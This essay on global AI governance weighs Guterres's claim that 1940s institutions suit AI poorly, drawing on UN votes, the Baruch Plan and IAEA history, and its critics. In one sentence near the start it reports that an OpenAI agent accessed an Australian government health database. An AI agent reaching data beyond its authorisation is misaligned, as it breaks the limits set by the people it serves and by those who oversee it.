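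France had to show that the issue concerned international peace and security, which is the Council's remit. It argued that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A state or group that could not have planned a serious attack before might now be able to. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

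The briefing matters because the Council, unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, can bind states and deal with military AI. But the United States and China, which both have a veto, took opposite positions in response.

Some countries were meanwhile making their own arrangements. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions of like-minded states and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. China has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and intends to base in Shanghai. The incident deal covers only two countries, but their companies build almost all the leading models. The Dialogue has no equivalent because states left incident sharing out of its terms.

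### What Guterres asked for in November

In November, Guterres presented his proposal for a joint risk framework with independent oversight to both the Security Council and the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

In Barbados, Guterres said that countries should use comparable evaluations and common terms, and learn from serious incidents, while keeping their own national approaches. He said they also needed to be able to test whether a system works safely in local conditions. This is far more modest than the agency with inspectors that he had been open to in 2023. Comparable tests would let a regulator in one country use results from another, even if the two countries set different limits. Independent oversight would be harder, because it requires the authority to demand information from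 companies, which neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has.

By then the training network had 27 centres in five regions, while the fund was still a proposal. A second brief from the Panel, dated 22 November, covered building countries' capacity to use and govern AI. Guterres cited it as evidence that countries were making progress, including in checking whether systems are safe across languages and cultures.

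### The Russian draft

A day or two after the Barbados summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, in which all 193 members can vote on economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance that dealt with the two bodies. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, so more states withheld their support than gave it. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions, but it was an early report. It was published before midnight on 24 November, New York time, so the vote took place by then and not on the 25th, the date of the press release.

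Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. All but Burkina Faso had also backed Russia's 2024 attempt to amend the Pact for the Future. According to EconoTimes, the draft would have the Assembly endorse the UN as a forum on how AI can serve development, excluding military uses. It also addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue, and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

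Russia presented the draft as a defence of countries that do not lead in AI. Aleshin (2026), reporting for Russia's state broadcaster in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, writes that the sponsors argued AI must not be the monopoly of a few states or companies and that developing countries need wider access. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, accused Western states of using pretexts to delay important decisions. Russia also told the committee that the draft created no duplicate processes. Cuba said developing countries needed a real part in making AI, using it and setting its rules, which is close to what Guterres has said since 2024.

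The opponents gave several different reasons:

| State or group | Stated reason for its position |
|---|---|
| United States | The text favours particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally |
| European Union (Ireland speaking) | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process before the substantive talks |
| United Kingdom | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
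| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Mainly procedural |

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the Russian draft. Most of the stated objections are about how and when Russia brought the text forward, not about having a Panel or a Dialogue. The February vote supports this reading. Only the United States and Paraguay opposed the appointment of the Panel's members then, so at least 55 of the 57 states that voted against the Russian draft had not opposed the appointments. Distrust of Russia probably also lost the draft some votes, although EconoTimes does not list it as a reason.

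Some states that did not oppose the draft also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Every country has a right to attend, but a delegation has to pay for its flights and find somebody who understands the subject.

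The committee took recorded votes on twelve of its thirteen texts that day. But 57 votes against was unusual, since texts on trade and on sand and dust storms each passed with three against. The Assembly had set the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote.

The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December, according to Kommersant. The same 193 states vote there, so the result will probably be similar.

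## Does the argument hold up against its critics?

Guterres's critics mostly attack the Panel, the Dialogue or the UN's ambitions in general, and say much less about his claim that institutions from the 1940s are the wrong ones for AI. The best tests of that claim are the UN's own history and the laws that already existed when he spoke.

### The Charter and the atomic bomb

The UN almost immediately faced a technology its founders had not planned for. States signed the Charter on 26 June 1945. The United States tested the first atomic bomb twenty days later and dropped another on Hiroshima on 6 August.

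John Foster Dulles, who had advised the American delegation at the UN's founding conference, made an early version of Guterres's argument in April 1950, when the organisation was not yet five years old. He said that the Charter and the UN's membership were "dated 1945", according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *United Nations Charter; It Should Be Reviewed* (1950). In the same speech he made both the representation claim, that new national forces had emerged, and the technology claim, that an atomic age had dawned.

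By 1953 Dulles was Secretary of State and put it more strongly, calling the Charter "obsolete before it actually came into force" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *A tragic illusion*, 2020). In September 1955 he told the General Assembly that "Our Charter is a pre-atomic-age Charter" and asked for a conference to review it, partly to consider giving the UN more authority over atomic weapons. But a few sentences later he called the Charter "flexible and workable", according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *518th Plenary Meeting* (1955).

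Events between 1946 and 1957 suggest that the institutions' age was not the main obstacle. On 24 January 1946, three months to the day after the Charter took effect, the Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. Of the 51 members, 47 voted in favour and none against, according to the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946). The Assembly acted this quickly because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had settled the matter in Moscow the month before.

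The commission also had expertise. Robert Oppenheimer and other American consultants had drafted a detailed plan by March, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. They wanted an international authority to own or run the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. In June the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a version with one major change, which was that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its own bombs once the authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan on 31 December 1946, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and it was never adopted.

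Guterres could fairly reply that the veto is part of the 1945 design, so an institution built differently might have adopted the plan. But it probably could not have carried the plan out, because removing the veto would not have changed the Soviet or American government's plans. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who led the Soviet side in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up (the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). The Americans refused to surrender their bombs without controls.

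President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Eighty-one states approved its statute in October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957 (IAEA (2016)). Governments created it as an autonomous organisation within the UN system without having to rewrite the Charter. This supports Guterres's view that states can add new institutions while keeping the Charter, but it undercuts the idea that the old design had held them back.

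The case answers Guterres only by implication, and part of it supports him. The agency was created more than eleven years after the Assembly's first resolution. A similar delay over AI would be far more serious, because the Panel found that AI's capabilities were growing quickly. Guterres may therefore be right that governing AI is urgent, but wrong about what causes the delay.

The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* offers some support for the view that the UN's age is the problem, noting that many of its procedures come from "an era of telegrams". But the General Assembly of 1946 set up its commission in three months, while today's Assembly took nearly seventeen months after the summit to appoint the Panel. The comparison is a little unfair, since naming twelve governments is quicker than choosing forty experts. Still, the Assembly has grown from 51 members to 193, and some of the slowness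 comes from the wider membership that Guterres wants institutions to reflect.

### Was there a legal vacuum?

Taken literally, Guterres's statement at the summit that companies were developing AI in "a moral and legal vacuum" was wrong. The European Union's AI Act had entered into force seven weeks earlier. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had opened a treaty on AI for signature that month. UNESCO, itself a UN agency, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

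Fiona Alexander, a former US Department of Commerce official, made this point before the summit in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA. She listed the Act and the treaty alongside work by the G7, the OECD, the ITU and UNESCO, and complained that the UN's headquarters was failing to build on what the specialised agencies already did. She also noted that the General Assembly had itself agreed a text on AI in March 2024. She was objecting to duplication and did not address Guterres's phrase, but her list is a fairly complete answer to it.

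The best defence of Guterres is that these rules left large gaps. The AI Act's prohibitions did not apply until February 2025. The treaty had not taken effect and would bind only the states that joined it. UNESCO's recommendation and the Assembly's text were not binding. A company that released a model in Nairobi or Jakarta in September 2024 might have had to obey local data or consumer protection laws, but no binding international rules on AI were yet in effect.

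*The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, a PassBlue article by former UN Development Programme official Gabriel Accascina, describes a case from 2026. The US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later allowed its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. European officials publicly resented depending on Washington's decisions. The case suggests that "vacuum" is not the best description, because there was plenty of law and a government applied it quickly. But people in other countries had no say in it, which is evidence for the representation claim. The case counts somewhat against the technology claim, because an ordinary government department with legal authority kept up.

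### New bodies under an old Assembly

If, as Guterres argues, institutions from the 1940s cannot cope with AI, it seems odd that governments put the new Panel and Dialogue under the UN, which is one of them. *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), published by the London think tank Chatham House, comes close to this objection but does not direct it at Guterres. It counts both bodies among the "traditional international institutions" that it considers increasingly ill-suited to an unpredictable AI crisis.

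Guterres can partly answer his critics, because his complaint about representation was never mainly about the General Assembly, where every state already has one vote. It is also hard to see what other institution could have created a body for all countries. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's President, admitted in Geneva in July 2026 that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". She then said of the UN, "We would never be able to build this again." If she is right, a state that finds the UN too slow should still hesitate before trying to replace it.

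States can move faster in a smaller group. A year after China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres in attendance (China's State Council). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organisation sits outside the UN system and that its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. But 164 UN members were not among the founders.

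This answer works only for the representation claim. The Assembly has no special advantage in understanding AI or acting quickly on it, and consulting everyone takes time. The Panel partly avoids this problem because its members do not negotiate their findings with governments, but any action on those findings still depends on governments.

### Too weak to matter?

Chatham House mainly criticizes the remedy, calling the new UN bodies "mostly powerless". They cannot enforce anything, their funding is uncertain while the United States is cutting money for the UN, and they must work amid rivalry between the United States and China. Even a well-run Panel might fall behind the technology. The think tank asks whether such institutions could warn of a looming catastrophe and broker the cooperation needed to prevent it.

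The record since then mostly supports this criticism. For example, the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in could not prevent another. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, add that researchers and civil society groups had already documented many of the harms discussed in Geneva. They argue that what's lacking is action, which another forum does not provide.

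Accascina goes further and argues that the UN has the wrong focus. It studies how societies receive AI, but has no technical staff where companies train and test the leading models. Britain and the United States already test such models before release, under voluntary agreements with the main developers. He proposes giving the other 191 member states the same assurance through a small UN evaluation unit, built from existing resources such as the UN's International Computing Centre. Companies would extend their voluntary agreements to this unit.

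This is more practical than a new agency because it needs no treaty. But it does need companies to volunteer, and half of the present arrangement belongs to the US government, which opposes global governance of AI. Accascina takes hope from the IAEA, which he says was politically impossible in 1953 and operating in 1957. His count leaves out a failed first attempt that began in 1946. With that included, the process took eleven years, which makes the precedent less encouraging.

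The best reply to critics who call the UN bodies weak is that binding rules are not available. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in Geneva that such rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Weak bodies should therefore be compared with having none, and Chatham House itself concludes that imperfect cooperation is better than none and that non-binding norms "can still be powerful".

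Technical standards show how that might work. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many products. The standard is voluntary, but if a health ministry wrote such a standard into its purchasing contracts, suppliers would have to comply to win them. Aneja and Gupta recommend purchasing standards and disclosure requirements for much the same reason.

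Standards also have a problem of representation. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the ITU's push on evaluation, Stokel-Walker reports, and Chinese companies and institutions are prominent across its standards work. Every country may take part, but few have the engineers to do so. Shared evidence is easier to defend, because a government without its own testers can still read the Panel's findings. It is unclear whether any government has yet changed a decision because of them.

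### Too strong to allow?

Other critics fear that the UN will gain too much power over AI. Alexander attacked Guterres most directly, in a 2024 article, though for his conduct rather than his argument about 1945. She reported speculation that he was attempting "bureaucratic empire building". The Advisory Body had published interim recommendations within two months of its creation and then, she wrote, ignored most of the feedback. Its main proposals appeared in the draft Compact while its members were still debating them. UN officials also used a "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless someone objects. She thought this pressed governments into accepting wording they disliked, although the United States, European states, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand did object.

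Alexander was right about the timing, since the April 2024 draft already included the Panel and the Dialogue. She complained that governments had not openly negotiated the text, and Russia's deputy foreign minister made a similar complaint at the summit, although she feared that the UN would help Russia and China control the internet and he feared interference in states' affairs. But the two bodies that resulted do not look much like an empire, since they have no budget of their own.

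Her underlying objection is that she prefers forums where companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments, as they have long done for the internet. If she is right, one vote per state is a poor measure of representation, because a government may silence the people it speaks for. Guterres also wants more room for civil society, so this objection counts against his reliance on the UN more than against his aim.

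The US government objects to any global authority over AI, however it is run. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later President Trump told the General Assembly that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, 2026). He wanted allies and partners to share the benefits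 instead.

In these remarks, Trump and Kratsios reject the remedy without disputing that the UN's institutions are old or unrepresentative. They would presumably reject it even if the UN were perfectly representative. The case for their position is that a global authority could delay useful technology everywhere at once and give rival governments influence over American companies.

Supporters could reply that the Panel and the Dialogue control nothing, but Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. That drift is possible, since the coming review of the Compact could lead to a treaty, though the United States would not have to join it. The United States has also accepted a deal with China on AI incidents, so it does not object to every international arrangement.

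Some of the people whom global rules would constrain asked for such rules at the same Council meeting. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for common testing standards, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "We could lose control of the future to AI." Their companies might gain from rules that also bound their competitors, but their testimony makes it harder to present regulation as a scheme against American industry.

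China takes the opposite line in public. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and that developing countries needed more representation (Xinhua), which is very close to Guterres's language. In November Fu again called the UN the "main channel" for governing technology, and objected to "technological barriers" and to stretching the idea of national security (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). China has an obvious interest in this position because the United States limits its access to advanced chips.

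China may support the UN as a forum without accepting inspections. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN framework, which seems about right. Accascina sees little willingness in the United States or China to open their laboratories to outsiders. China's emphasis on sovereignty would make intrusive checks difficult. China has also built its own AI organisation outside the UN, while calling the UN the main channel. As in 1946, the two strongest powers disagree about the terms on which anyone else might control the technology.

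### Naming concentrated power without changing it

McNeil (2026) raises a different objection in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. He argues that the Panel warns that a few companies and countries control AI, while the UN promotes a rapid spread of AI that depends on those same companies. A country that builds its own data centre through a domestic firm may still need Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models, so it gains more AI without much more control over it. The global fund that Guterres proposed could make this dependence worse if the large companies contributed computing power, models and training to it.

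McNeil's criticism is aimed at the UN as a whole, but it applies directly to Guterres because he proposed the fund. Another UN initiative lends the criticism some support. In July 2026 the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission with more than 40 members, including executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE. The commission's critics pointed out that it had no members from civil society or universities.

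It is a little unfair to fault the Panel for recommending no redistribution, since governments forbade it to prescribe policy. McNeil also concedes that the UN cannot impose redistribution. Models with downloadable weights leave their users less dependent on the developer, and even a country that controls no part of the supply chain could learn to check what it buys. President Macron argued at the General Assembly that states should be able to audit AI models themselves and not depend on a few private companies.

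These replies only partly answer the objection. Guterres says a few companies should not control AI, yet training centres and a fund would leave them in control. To change that, states would need measures such as competition law, public ownership of computing power or limits on what one company may hold. He has not made any of these central to his case, and the UN could not enact them.

### What a seat for every country can do

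Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, gives the fullest defence of governing AI through the UN. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, he argues that the UN is the only platform on which every country can help shape global rules. Many developing countries have spent years trying to change tax and debt arrangements that others designed. They want a part in AI governance now, before they depend on technology and rules they did not help to make.

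Guterres also argues that AI rules would be more effective if countries coordinated them. More than eighty countries are working on AI strategies or laws, often with incompatible aims. He expects that, without a common forum, these efforts will leave gaps in which a system that crosses borders can do harm and nobody is clearly responsible. Such a forum could narrow those gaps, provided that governments then bring their laws closer together.

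This is a good answer to the representation claim. It also partly answers Alexander's preference for other forums, since many countries had no place in the main ones. But universal membership does not make an evaluation more accurate, shorten a negotiation or oblige a developer to disclose its test results. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank that studies conflict, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is not leading on AI but has not yet been shut out.

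The UN's large membership could help it govern AI, because most member states buy AI even though few build it. If enough of them refused to buy systems that had not passed a common test, American and Chinese developers would have a reason to take the test even if their own governments objected. The buyers would have to agree on the test and update it as the models changed.
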